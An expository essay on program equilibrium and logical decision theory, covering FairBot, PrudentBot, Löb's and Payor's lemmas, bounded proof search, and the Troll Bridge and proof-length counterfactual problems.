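A program can also compare source code instead of predicting its opponent. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and an author who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so they are in equilibrium. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee described such programs in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz. But CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with one variable renamed. An author could give it a list of acceptable programs, but would then have to do all the reasoning about which ones to trust. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work this out for itself.

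### FairBot

Their answer was FairBot, whose rule looks like this in code:

```
def FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C": return C
    return D
```

As before, an imaginary oracle reports whether PA proves the sentence. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot cannot be exploited.

The outcome is less clear when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first showed, in an unpublished draft, that they cooperate. Let F be the sentence "FairBot(FairBot) = C". If PA proves F, FairBot's proof search succeeds and it cooperates, so F is true. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F. Both programs therefore find a proof of F and cooperate.

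This proof uses the fact that the players are identical, so that one sentence describes both moves. Barasz and colleagues also give a proof for two different implementations. Let A say that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. Reason in PA:

1. From the code of the two programs, □B → A and □A → B.
2. Suppose □(A ∧ B). Then □A and □B.
3. By line 1, A and B.
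4. So □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. The two programs can be in different programming languages, and they can even search for proofs in different theories. The argument still works if both theories prove everything that is provable in some third theory that can carry it out. For example, one theory may have an axiom stating that PA is consistent and the other an axiom stating that PA is inconsistent.

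Two FairBots form a program equilibrium. FairBot does not cooperate with defectors, so a program that faces it never gets 3, and neither author can improve on 2 by submitting a different program.

The argument leads to cooperation because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of cooperation and defects by default. PA can't infer that FairBot defects against itself from the assumption that PA proves it does, because PA would also have to prove that it doesn't prove the opposite. That would require proving its own consistency, which it can't do. PA therefore doesn't prove □¬F → ¬F, and Löb's theorem does not apply to ¬F. Critch and colleagues define CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which is FairBot with C and D exchanged. CUPOD cooperates by default and never exploits its opponent, but the corresponding Löbian argument shows that two CUPODs find a proof of defection, so both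 defect and get 1 each.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Some readers may think cooperating is the decent thing to do. Barasz and colleagues reply that many things in the world act like CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to repay them. For example, a person with a cold could describe the virus as cooperating by not mutating into something worse, but that is no reason to spread it.

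They therefore add a second test:

```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D": return C
    return D
```

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the new test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3.

The new test needs the stronger theory, PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, but PA+1 can, so PA+1 proves that FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could not confirm that its copy defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against the copy.

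PA can also prove that these PA+1 proofs exist. So when PrudentBot plays FairBot or a copy of itself, PA proves that it cooperates exactly if PA proves that its opponent does. This is the same loop as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again gives cooperation. The payoffs, with the row program's first, are these:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
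| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Barasz and colleagues call all four programs modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on which statements are provable about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler modal agents. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it reacts to the wording of its opponent's code. An algorithm based on the provability logic GL computes how any two modal agents play against each other, and two of the authors wrote a program that checked the results.

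PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third party such as DefectBot. A modal agent that checks only how its opponent plays against it cannot provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. PA proves the same about CooperateBot, so the agent cannot distinguish the two.

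No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. The same difficulty arises among modal agents. If two of them ever behave differently, a third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. One such agent is TrollBot, which is unrelated to the troll in Troll Bridge. It cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues also describe increasingly slow variants of FairBot, and every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slowest of them. They think one should not expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal criterion that excludes it.

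*Robust Cooperation* also admits that its setting is artificial, since it assumes perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly enormous computations. It leaves open how such programs would choose between several good outcomes in other games. It shows that this kind of cooperation is possible but does not claim that it is practical.

### How a short proof replaces a long computation

FairBot works out its opponent's move without running the opponent. It uses a general argument based on one fact about the code, that a successful search leads to cooperation. Short, abstract reasoning like this matters most for real programs, whose searches have limits.

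Critch and colleagues use the name DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", for a version of FairBot that checks every string of up to k characters to see whether it is a proof that its opponent cooperates. With an alphabet of 100 characters, it may have to check more than 100ᵏ strings, and a record of that search would not fit into k characters. Two copies can still find a proof that they cooperate, because the Löbian proof does not record the search. It applies to every limit at once, and adapting it to a particular k requires little more than writing down k.

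The length of the proof still matters. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CUPOD with a proof limit of ten characters cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because even the obvious proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

The bounded version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved in 2016 gives conditions under which a limited search finds its proof. Write □ₖX for "X has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the theory proves that □ₖp(k) implies p(k) for every k above some number. Then for every sufficiently large k, p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. (Critch's version allows other search limits in place of k, as long as they grow fast enough compared with the logarithm of k.)

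The theorem needs two conditions on the length of proofs. The theory must be able to write the number k in roughly log k characters, as decimal notation does. It must also be able to verify a proof of a given length by a second proof that is not too much longer, and Critch assumed that the length of the second proof is at most proportional to that of the first. The argument then follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths:

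1. Choose a limit g(k) much smaller than k, and a sentence L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose L(k) has such a proof. Verifying it and combining the pieces gives a proof of p(k). This proof is longer than g(k), but it is shorter than k if g(k) is small enough.
3. So □ₖp(k), and by the assumption of the theorem, p(k).
4. Lines 2 and 3 prove L(k) by one argument for all large k. Applying the argument to a particular k adds about log k characters, so the proof has fewer than g(k) characters if k is large.
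5. L(k) therefore has the short proof that line 2 supposed, and p(k) follows.

Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". FairBot's code ensures that □ₖp(k) implies p(k) for every k, so two copies cooperate when k is large enough. Critch extended this result to programs with different code and different limits. His theorem covers any program that cooperates whenever it can prove its opponent's cooperation within k characters plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If the allowance grows fast enough, two such programs cooperate when both their values of k exceed some threshold.

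Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked the bounded theorem and FairBot's cooperation in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs. They also proved a weaker form of Critch's assumption about how long a proof must be to verify another proof. In their system, verifying a proof of length ℓ takes a proof no longer than a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. This is enough because the argument verifies only proofs that are very short compared with k. They show that a threshold for "large enough" k exists but don't compute it, and it could be very large. If g(k) is the square of log₂ k, its sixteenth power stays below k only when k is above 2²⁵⁶. That number comes from a worst-case bound, and the actual proofs may be far shorter.

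PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limited proof search. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for limited programs with the right parameters, while Critch, Dennis and Russell doubted that existing results were enough for every modal agent. Duclaux and colleagues found that this doubt is justified for PrudentBot, at least if both of its tests have the same limit of k characters. PrudentBot's copy defects against DefectBot only because the copy's own proof search fails, and PrudentBot must prove this failure within k characters. The unlimited program can use PA+1, which supplies the needed assumption of consistency, but for a limited program the only substitute is a larger limit. Whether k characters are enough depends on an open problem about how long a proof a theory needs to show that it has no contradiction of a given length. Two PrudentBots cooperate if the proof fits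 within the limit and defect otherwise.

Duclaux and colleagues settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. Their proof system treats C and D symmetrically, so exchanging the two letters throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Since CUPOD is DUPOC with the letters exchanged, the two programs make opposite moves against each other. DUPOC is unexploitable, so it cannot cooperate while CUPOD defects. Therefore DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit.

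These searches are still far too long to run, and Duclaux and colleagues proved the outcomes as theorems about the programs instead of running them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) addresses the practical obstacles by having language models interpret the opponent's program approximately. That interpretation can be wrong, so the method lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

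### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

In 2023 Critch published a simpler route to cooperation in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It relies on a lemma by James Payor: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Each line of the proof is a theorem of PA:

1. x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because PA proves line 1 and can combine it with a proof of x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
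4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because PA proves line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch's follow-up, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, puts this into words. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if it cooperates whenever it has verified that it will (□x → x). By the lemma, if the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy, then it cooperates.

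The proof is shorter than that of Löb's theorem and needs no self-referential sentence L. It also assumes less about □, because it doesn't use the step from □x to □□x. In PA, though, the lemma proves nothing that Löb's theorem doesn't, since the formalised version of Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x.

Critch applies Payor's lemma to three programs, each with its own proof system that extends PA. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □E mean that all three systems prove E. Each program cooperates if its system proves □E → E. If all three systems prove □E → E, all three programs cooperate. This gives □(□E → E) → E, so E is provable by Payor's lemma. Critch counts about six lines of logic in this proof, compared with about eighteen in one that first proves Löb's theorem. If each program instead looked for a proof that the other two cooperate, all three would still cooperate,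 but the proof would involve more nesting.

In the two-player case, let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The first program cooperates exactly when PA proves □A → B, "if PA proves that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". A commenter showed that this program makes the same moves as FairBot. If it cooperates, then □(□A → B). Its cooperation is equivalent to the existence of a proof, so Σ1-completeness gives □A and □□A. Together, □□A and □(□A → B) give □B. Conversely, a proof of B also yields a proof of □A → B, so □B makes the program cooperate. A is therefore equivalent to □B, which is FairBot's rule.

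Another commenter worried about the conditional □A → B because it is true whenever □A is false. If PA could prove that A has no proof, the program would cooperate merely because the conditional is vacuously true. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this about any sentence, because doing so would prove its own consistency. This protection is weaker when proof length is limited, since PA can prove that a particular limited search fails. The discussion under Critch's post sketches two proposals for limited versions of the result.

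Payor's lemma may also work for agents that assign probabilities to logical statements. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that Löb's theorem fails in reflective theories of logical uncertainty, and proposes using a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma instead. In May 2026, the LessWrong reference page *Payor's Lemma* still described the probabilistic generalisation as a possibility.

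The commenter who describes the original idea as his own, evidently Payor, does not think the Löbian proof is a good model of choosing. He wants an agent to see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it. If Alice reads Bob's code and finds that his move depends on what he concludes about her, she should stop simulating him, treat his conclusion as settled by her own choice, and ask what he will do given that conclusion. Payor calls this cutting the loop. It ends the regress of mutual prediction, but Bob's move still varies with Alice's, so Alice is following the link between them.

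### What it costs to hold the opponent's move fixed

A causal agent cuts that link. Against FairBot, as against a copy of itself, it expects defecting to earn it 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so it defects. The sentence "this agent cooperates with FairBot" is then false, so a sound theory does not prove it. FairBot's proof search fails, and FairBot defects too. Both players get 1, whereas two FairBots get 2 each. Reading the opponent's code more carefully would not help the causal agent, because even if it became certain that FairBot would cooperate, it would still defect to get 3.

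Causal decision theorists can defend the agent. Both programs are final by the time it runs, so nothing it computes can affect the other program. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if FairBot cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if FairBot defects. FairBot in fact defected, so the agent did as well as it could. On this view, the agent lost a point because its opponent treats some kinds of program worse than others. Ken Binmore studied games between programs that exchange their code as early as the 1980s, but he still rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

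The agent cannot get the payoff of 3 by defecting against a cooperating FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it proves that the agent cooperates, and a sound theory proves only true statements. FairBot also cannot find its proof of mutual cooperation and then defect as a last step. A program with that step in its code would defect, so the proof would not exist. An agent that holds FairBot's move fixed gives weight to a combination of moves that the two programs cannot produce, just as it does against its own copy.

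A causal decision theorist who is choosing which program to write, rather than what a running program should do, has no reason to disagree. The opponent reads the code, so the choice of program does cause the opponent's move. Against FairBot, a program that provably cooperates gets 2 and every other program gets at most 1. The dispute is therefore about how the program should reason once it is running. FairBot's success doesn't settle that, because FairBot contains no payoffs and compares no options, but follows a rule that its author chose.

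FairBot's success also doesn't ensure that program authors would choose it, since two DefectBots are in equilibrium too. Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibrium a population would reach, using slightly different payoffs and a library of eight programs that included limited versions of FairBot and CUPOD. In their model, programs meet at random, and those that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% did. These results depend on which programs are in the library. Duclaux and colleagues also had to assume an answer to the open problem about proof length for some pairs of programs. With the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations of the original eight programs reached full cooperation.

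FairBot's cooperation also requires that a change in a player's behaviour show up in what the opponent reads. Duclaux and colleagues consider players whose programs receive only partial information about each other. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. If two such programs cooperated, either player could switch to a lookalike that defects and get 3, because the opponent would receive the same information and still cooperate. Mutual defection is then the only outcome of any equilibrium in which neither author picks a program at random, and a player is right to treat the opponent's move as fixed.

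## The inference that both problems share

When FairBot can read a player's whole program, the player gains by inferring something about FairBot's move from its own, but an agent in Troll Bridge loses by inferring something about arithmetic from its own crossing. The same short program can face both problems, and its reasoning begins the same way in each.

### One agent, two derivations

```
def A():
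    if PA proves "A() = a → U() = good": return a
    return b
```

Against FairBot, *a* is cooperating, *b* is defecting and the good utility is 2. The agent has no reason to aim for 3, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector if PA is sound. At the bridge, *a* is crossing, *b* is staying and the good utility is 10. Eisenstat used an agent of this form in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, and the bridge derivation below is his, apart from the story and the payoffs. The derivation against FairBot follows from the definitions of the two programs.

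| Step | Against FairBot | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose I cooperate. | Suppose I cross. |
| 2 | Then my search succeeded, so □(I cooperate → I get 2). | Then my search succeeded, so □(I cross → I get 10). |
| 3 | PA can verify that the search succeeds and that I then cooperate, so □(I cooperate). | PA can verify that the search succeeds and that I then cross, so □(I cross). |
| 4 | FairBot cooperates if this proof exists, so it cooperates. | Steps 2 and 3 give □(I get 10). Crossing pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so □(PA is consistent). |
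| 5 | We both cooperate, so I get 2. | By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge and I get −10. |

Step 3 uses Σ1-completeness, and it works because the agent runs only one search. "The agent takes a" then amounts to "a certain proof exists". An agent that looked for something better first would take a only after the earlier searches had failed, and PA cannot prove that a search through all its proofs fails. (PrudentBot needed PA+1 for the same reason.)

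PA can carry out both arguments. Against FairBot, it therefore proves that cooperating yields 2. The agent searches for a proof of this sentence, so it cooperates. FairBot finds a proof that the agent cooperates, and both get 2. At the bridge, PA proves that crossing yields −10. As with the longer program, a proof that crossing yields 10 would then make PA inconsistent, so if PA is consistent, the agent stays and gets 0.

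The first three steps are identical except for the names of the actions. In step 2, the agent reasons from the action to the search that causes it, an inference Eisenstat calls causally backwards. He accepts that the step is logically valid but denies that it describes what would happen if the agent took the action. He compares the problem to cutting the arrows into an action in a causal graph, and thinks logic does not yet have a good counterpart to that operation.

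Suppose an agent follows the analogy and holds fixed everything that its action does not cause. At the bridge, it keeps its prior probability that PA is inconsistent. If that is 1%, the expected value of crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so the agent crosses and gets 10. (An agent that acts only on proof would still stay, but it would no longer be certain of an explosion.) Against FairBot, the same policy leads to mutual defection, and both players get 1. An agent that allows every backward inference gets 2 against FairBot and 0 at the bridge. Neither policy does well on both problems, so a good rule would have to allow the inference against FairBot and block it at the bridge.

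### A bridge that is safe if PA proves it safe

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* reversed the troll's condition, so that the bridge is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might then reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and crossing earns 10. The commenter thought this reasoning was sane enough and that a ban on backward inferences would rule it out.

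Someone replied that the agent can prove this bridge safe without mentioning its own actions. Let S be "the bridge is safe". By the definition of the bridge, □S implies S, so PA proves S by Löb's theorem. A puzzle in *AI cooperation in practice*, a post about programs that have access to their own source code, has the same structure. A program searches an enormous but finite list of proofs and returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 otherwise. The bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that the program returns 1 if the search limit is large enough. In both cases the inference goes from a proof to its effect, so an agent that refuses all backward inferences can still cross the reversed bridge.

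The next proposal was a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent would decide to cross. A commenter objected that this condition can hold by accident. If the bridge is unsafe and the agent is not going to cross, both sides of the equivalence are false, so it is true, and staying off is still right. An agent that relied only on the equivalence would walk onto a dangerous bridge. The five-and-ten problem has the same weakness, except that here the misleading implication makes an action look good.

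Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if PA proves that the agent crosses, and that this is how the bridge works, not a coincidence. This bridge avoids both objections, because we cannot determine whether it is safe without considering the agent, and it responds to the agent's actual code. It is FairBot with different payoffs. The inference "If I cross, my search succeeded, so PA proves that I cross, so the bridge is safe" seems as reasonable here as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

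### Reasoning from causes to effects

Gurkenglas suggested studying an agent that accepts a proof about utility only if the proof never runs causally backwards. This restricts the steps of a proof, whereas the causal agent above holds other players' moves fixed. The difference matters, because PA can also prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot by reasoning forwards:

1. Suppose □(I cooperate).
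2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it proves that FairBot cooperates. It follows that □(I cooperate → I get 2).
3. My search therefore succeeds, and I cooperate.
4. So □(I cooperate) implies that I cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that I cooperate.

Each step of the argument goes from a proof to a search or from a search to an action. The agent's code implies that the agent cooperates if and only if its search succeeds, but the argument uses only the "if" direction.

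The proof of the explosion needs the "only if" half. A program that crosses whether or not its search succeeds satisfies the "if" half, and it gets 10 as long as PA is consistent. So no sound argument from the "if" half alone can show that crossing yields −10.

This rule is hard to state in terms of direction, though it seems to do what we wanted by keeping the cooperation and removing the certainty of an explosion. "If my search fails, I stay" runs from cause to effect, but in ordinary logic it is equivalent to "if I cross, my search succeeded", which runs from effect to cause. To block the second statement, the agent would have to ignore what it does when its search fails, or give up a basic rule of logic. Gurkenglas sketched an ordering of statements in which causation implies implication but not the reverse, and in which each agent's definition supplies its own causal connections. He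 did not develop it into a decision procedure.

The restriction is also less help to an agent that weighs risks. "Crossing yields −10" remains a theorem of PA even if the agent rejects the proof. An agent that respects logic gives the theorem probability 1, so its conditional expectation for crossing is still −10. To cross, it would have to evaluate the action without using a theorem it knows.

Against FairBot, the forward argument has a different limitation, which is that it predicts cooperation without comparing the agent's two options. This doesn't affect the short program above, which checks only one implication. But an agent that compared the proven payoffs of both actions would again need protection from spurious proofs about defecting.

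### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem is a standard example in decision theory of an action that is a symptom of something bad. Smoking is harmless in this problem, but a lesion both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Someone who would enjoy smoking has no causal reason to abstain. But if she treats her choice as evidence, choosing to smoke should raise her credence that she has the lesion, and the usual complaint about evidential decision theory (EDT) is that it implies that she should abstain.

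*Troll Bridge* compares its problem with the smoking lesion problem. In both, the agent may have an internal defect, which is a lesion in one case and an inconsistent logic in the other. The defect pushes the agent towards an action and also causes harm, through cancer or through the troll. The agent reasons from these facts to a conclusion that seems absurd, and so doesn't act. Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", because he finds the usual version badly set up.

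His dissatisfaction concerns a reply called the tickle defence. Suppose the lesion affects the choice only by producing an urge to smoke, and half the people with the urge have the lesion. Someone who notices her urge should give herself a 50% chance of having the lesion, and smoking does not change this, because people with the urge have the lesion equally often whether they smoke or not. Under EDT, she should then smoke. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation with philosophers from the funder Open Philanthropy, Demski said that EDT and CDT lead to the same choice in the smoking lesion problem and that Troll Bridge is needed to make them really differ. Garrabrant thought examples were easier to find and named the blackmail case, in which an EDT agent pays the researcher. He also warned that the tickle defence applies to ideal Bayesian reasoners, and no real agent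 is one.

The defence fails for the probabilistic agent at the bridge. The troll punishes that agent only if it crosses because it gave crossing probability zero. To reassure itself, the agent would have to know that it gives crossing a probability above zero, as the smoker knows of her urge. But the agent also knows the theorem that crossing leads to an explosion, and an explosion requires that the probability be zero. Together, these imply that it will not cross, so it would give crossing probability zero and its reassurance would be false. The smoker's knowledge of her urge, by contrast, leaves her free to smoke or abstain.

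We can't use the analogy to decide what to do about FairBot, because cooperation can be described in the same way, with a benefit in place of the harm. The agent may have a fortunate feature, a program that provably cooperates, that makes both it and FairBot cooperate. If it is wrong to avoid an action because it is a symptom of something bad, it should also be wrong to choose one because it is a symptom of something good. A causal decision theorist accepts both conclusions and therefore defects. Anyone who wants to cooperate with FairBot has to explain how a provably cooperative program differs from a gene that causes both the choice and the benefit.

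### The chess player's circle

Demski's chess player passes up a forced checkmate because it would endanger her queen, which she thinks only a bad player would do. She may be reasoning in a circle, avoiding the move only because it looks insane when it looks insane only because she avoids it.

Gurkenglas replied that the player's caution can be reasonable. A weak player may have some evidence that the sacrifice works but no proof, and the rule of thumb that queen sacrifices usually fail may then deserve more weight than her own calculation. Demski agreed, but he objected to counting the imagined move as new evidence that she will play badly afterwards, especially if the case against the move depends on that evidence.

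Gurkenglas then constructed a case in which such evidence is useful. Three subroutines with unknown weights vote on a chess player's moves. Timmy likes to move big pieces, Johnny likes good chess, and Spike wants to win given how the other two behave. Moves A and B both begin a gambit that Johnny would win 80% of the time if he played alone, and move C gives him 75%. Timmy would ruin the gambit. He gives no support to A, a little to B and full support to C. If B wins the vote, Timmy may have helped it win and so may have enough weight to spoil the later moves. Spike therefore wants to vote for A and against B, although Johnny rates the two equally. To reach this conclusion, Spike has to treat the chosen move as evidence about how well the player will continue.

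Demski conceded this point and kept only his objection to circular reasoning. That objection doesn't apply to Gurkenglas's player, because Timmy's tastes are known in advance, but Demski thinks it does apply to the probabilistic agent at the bridge. He added that he was not endorsing CDT. He has defended EDT against objections of this kind, and he says those defences work for the chess example but not for Troll Bridge.

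A ban on circular reasoning does not separate the two problems either, because the agent's first derivation against FairBot is also circular. Cooperating is good because FairBot will cooperate, FairBot will cooperate because the agent provably cooperates, and the agent provably cooperates because it has proved that cooperating is good. Before the agent considers its own reasoning, it has no grounds to conclude that FairBot will cooperate. The difference is that this circle leads to a payoff of 2, while the circle at the bridge makes the agent give up 10. A rule that approved circles according to their payoffs would need an independent way to compare those payoffs with what the agent would get otherwise, and that comparison is what the agent was trying to work out.

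### Other agents and one's own logic

FairBot's move does differ from a lesion in that it depends on the agent's code, so FairBot might move differently if the agent's program were different. The consistency of PA is like a lesion, because it does not depend on which program is deciding whether to cross the bridge. One might therefore follow links to what other agents do and cut links to facts about one's own logic.

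This distinction also handles the reverse of FairBot, an opponent that defects if and only if PA proves that the agent cooperates. Steps 1 to 3 are unchanged, but now they show that cooperating yields 0. If PA is consistent, the agent's search for a proof of 2 fails, so it defects. The opponent finds no proof of cooperation, so it cooperates, and the agent gets 3. As at the bridge, the backward inference predicts a bad outcome, but here the agent should accept it, because a program that cooperated after a successful search really would meet a defector. So we cannot reject backward inferences just because they make an action look disastrous.

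The troll is also an agent that reads source code and responds to what it finds, as FairBot does. When Gurkenglas asked for a chess game that would punish the agent's reasoning, Demski suggested making the troll the other player and the bridge a strategy. The opponent can see the agent's source code. It defeats the strategy if the agent adopted it for a foolish reason and otherwise lets it succeed, so an ordinary move by an opponent replaces the explosion. A rule that follows every link to another agent's behaviour would therefore allow the bad inference again.

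The agent also cannot cut every link to facts about its logic, because FairBot's move depends on one of them. FairBot cooperates if □(I cooperate), which is a claim about what PA proves, so an agent that held all such claims fixed would hold FairBot's move fixed too. The agent would instead have to let □(I cooperate) vary with its action while holding □⊥ fixed. But at the bridge, the corresponding claim □(I cross) leads to □⊥ by valid steps, with the help of the successful search. The agent would have to stop the derivation after step 3 and before the end of step 5, and nothing in the logic marks where to stop.

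The probabilistic version is even harder to classify. In it, the troll responds to whether the agent assigned probability zero to crossing, which is a fact about the agent's own beliefs rather than about the consistency of PA. Unlike a lesion, this fact depends on the program, because a different program would have different beliefs.

### Watching an agent and being one

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* would let an observer infer the explosion from the crossing but would not let the agent do so while it decides. With FairBot, an observer who knows both programs and sees the agent cooperate should infer that FairBot cooperates too. If the agent may not use this inference when it chooses, it treats FairBot's move as fixed and defects. The distinction explains how the same argument can be right for an observer and wrong for the agent, but as a rule for choosing it gives the same results as CDT,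 because the agent crosses the bridge and loses FairBot's cooperation.

Another commenter defended the agent at the bridge by denying that the two roles call for different reasoning. Judged from outside, an agent with this code crosses only if PA is inconsistent, so the agent is right about what kind of agent it is. The commenter compared it to an agent that acts only if it is certain its logic is consistent. That agent would never act, but it would not be making a mistake, because the certainty it requires does not exist.

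In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) uses the term "inferential theory" for the view that an agent should reason about an action exactly as it would about new information. He considers this the central intuition behind EDT but thinks it is probably wrong, because "crossing leads to an explosion" and "I cross" together imply an explosion, so an agent that evaluates actions this way will find the Troll Bridge argument hard to avoid. He proposes that counterfactual expectations should agree with conditional ones in the real world but may differ from them inside a hypothetical, such as the supposition that PA has proved that crossing is bad.

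In repeated play, the agent can check its expectation about FairBot by comparing the predicted payoff of 2 with what it receives each time it cooperates. At the bridge, the prediction of an explosion keeps the agent from crossing as long as PA is consistent, so neither the agent nor anyone watching it sees the prediction fail.

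## Why the length of a proof does not tell good links from bad

The direction of an inference and its subject matter both failed to give a workable rule for when an agent may reason from its action to a successful search. Scott Garrabrant proposed using the length of the proof instead, which is easier to measure.

His conjecture, from a 2015 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that for two sentences φ and ψ, if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than any proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is what would really happen if φ were true. The conjecture is informal because there is no agreed definition of "what would really happen".

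### The appeal of short proofs

If an agent does not take an action, assuming that it does contradicts its code, and everything follows from a contradiction. Yet some consequences of an impossible assumption seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If it were true, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. That would still seem right if someone proved that P ≠ NP, even though P = NP would then imply anything. Proof length could explain the difference, because the failure of cryptography follows from P = NP fairly directly, while deriving its survival would require the whole proof that P ≠ NP.

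The same idea applies to actions. Suppose an agent runs a million-step calculation to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten, and takes the five. Garrabrant's test picks the right payoff for taking the ten, because "If it takes the ten, it gets 10" follows from the payoff program in a line or two. "If it takes the ten, it gets 0" is also a theorem, but unless there is a shortcut, its proof has to follow the calculation to the end to show that the agent doesn't take the ten.

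Demski writes in *Troll Bridge* that this approach essentially generalises the chicken rule. The chicken rule prevents PA from proving that the agent will not take an action. Garrabrant's test allows such a proof, as long as it is much longer than the proofs the agent relies on. Demski also reports that Troll Bridge was invented as an objection to this approach.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

The objection appeared in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. With "cross" and "stay" in place of Eisenstat's numbered actions, his two programs are these:

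```
def U():
    if A() = cross:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        else:                return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10": return cross
    return stay
```

The agent needs no other search, because staying clearly gives 5. PA proves C → U() = 0, where C is "A() = cross", by the same steps that gave −10 at the troll's bridge. If the agent crosses, its search succeeded, so PA proves that the agent gets 10 and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the agent gets 0.

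PA does not prove the opposite, C → U() ≠ 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove the sentence the agent searches for, so the agent would cross and get 0. PA can prove this, so a proof that crossing never yields 0 would give a proof that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA has no such proof if it is consistent.

No case could favour the conjecture more, since one implication has a proof and its rival has none. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had crossed, it would have received 0. It also implies that PA would then have been inconsistent, because PA proves C → □⊥ but not C → ¬□⊥. Eisenstat finds both conclusions wrong, since one would expect crossing to yield 10 and PA to remain consistent. He allows that someone might divide their belief between 0 and 10, but it would still be strange to be certain of 0, the less plausible outcome.

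### The same example with a search limit

Eisenstat also considers an agent that checks only proofs of up to n characters, to address the objection that a missing proof is not the same as a long one. PA can then prove, by running the agent, that it stays, so PA proves both that crossing yields 0 and that crossing yields 10. The two proofs have very different lengths.

The argument for 0 works as before, because a proof of at most n characters is still a proof. The limit appears in the argument only as a written number, so the whole proof has length of order log n. Doubling n adds at most a fixed number of characters.

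If PA is consistent, every proof of C → U() = 10 is longer than n characters. If there were a proof of n characters or fewer, the agent would find it and cross. PA would then prove that the agent crosses, and so prove both that it gets 10 and that it gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, log₂ n is about 30, so the proof of C → U() = 0 needs some fixed number of characters plus a multiple of 30, while the proof of C → U() = 10 needs more than a billion. As n grows, the ratio of the second length to the first exceeds any fixed bound.

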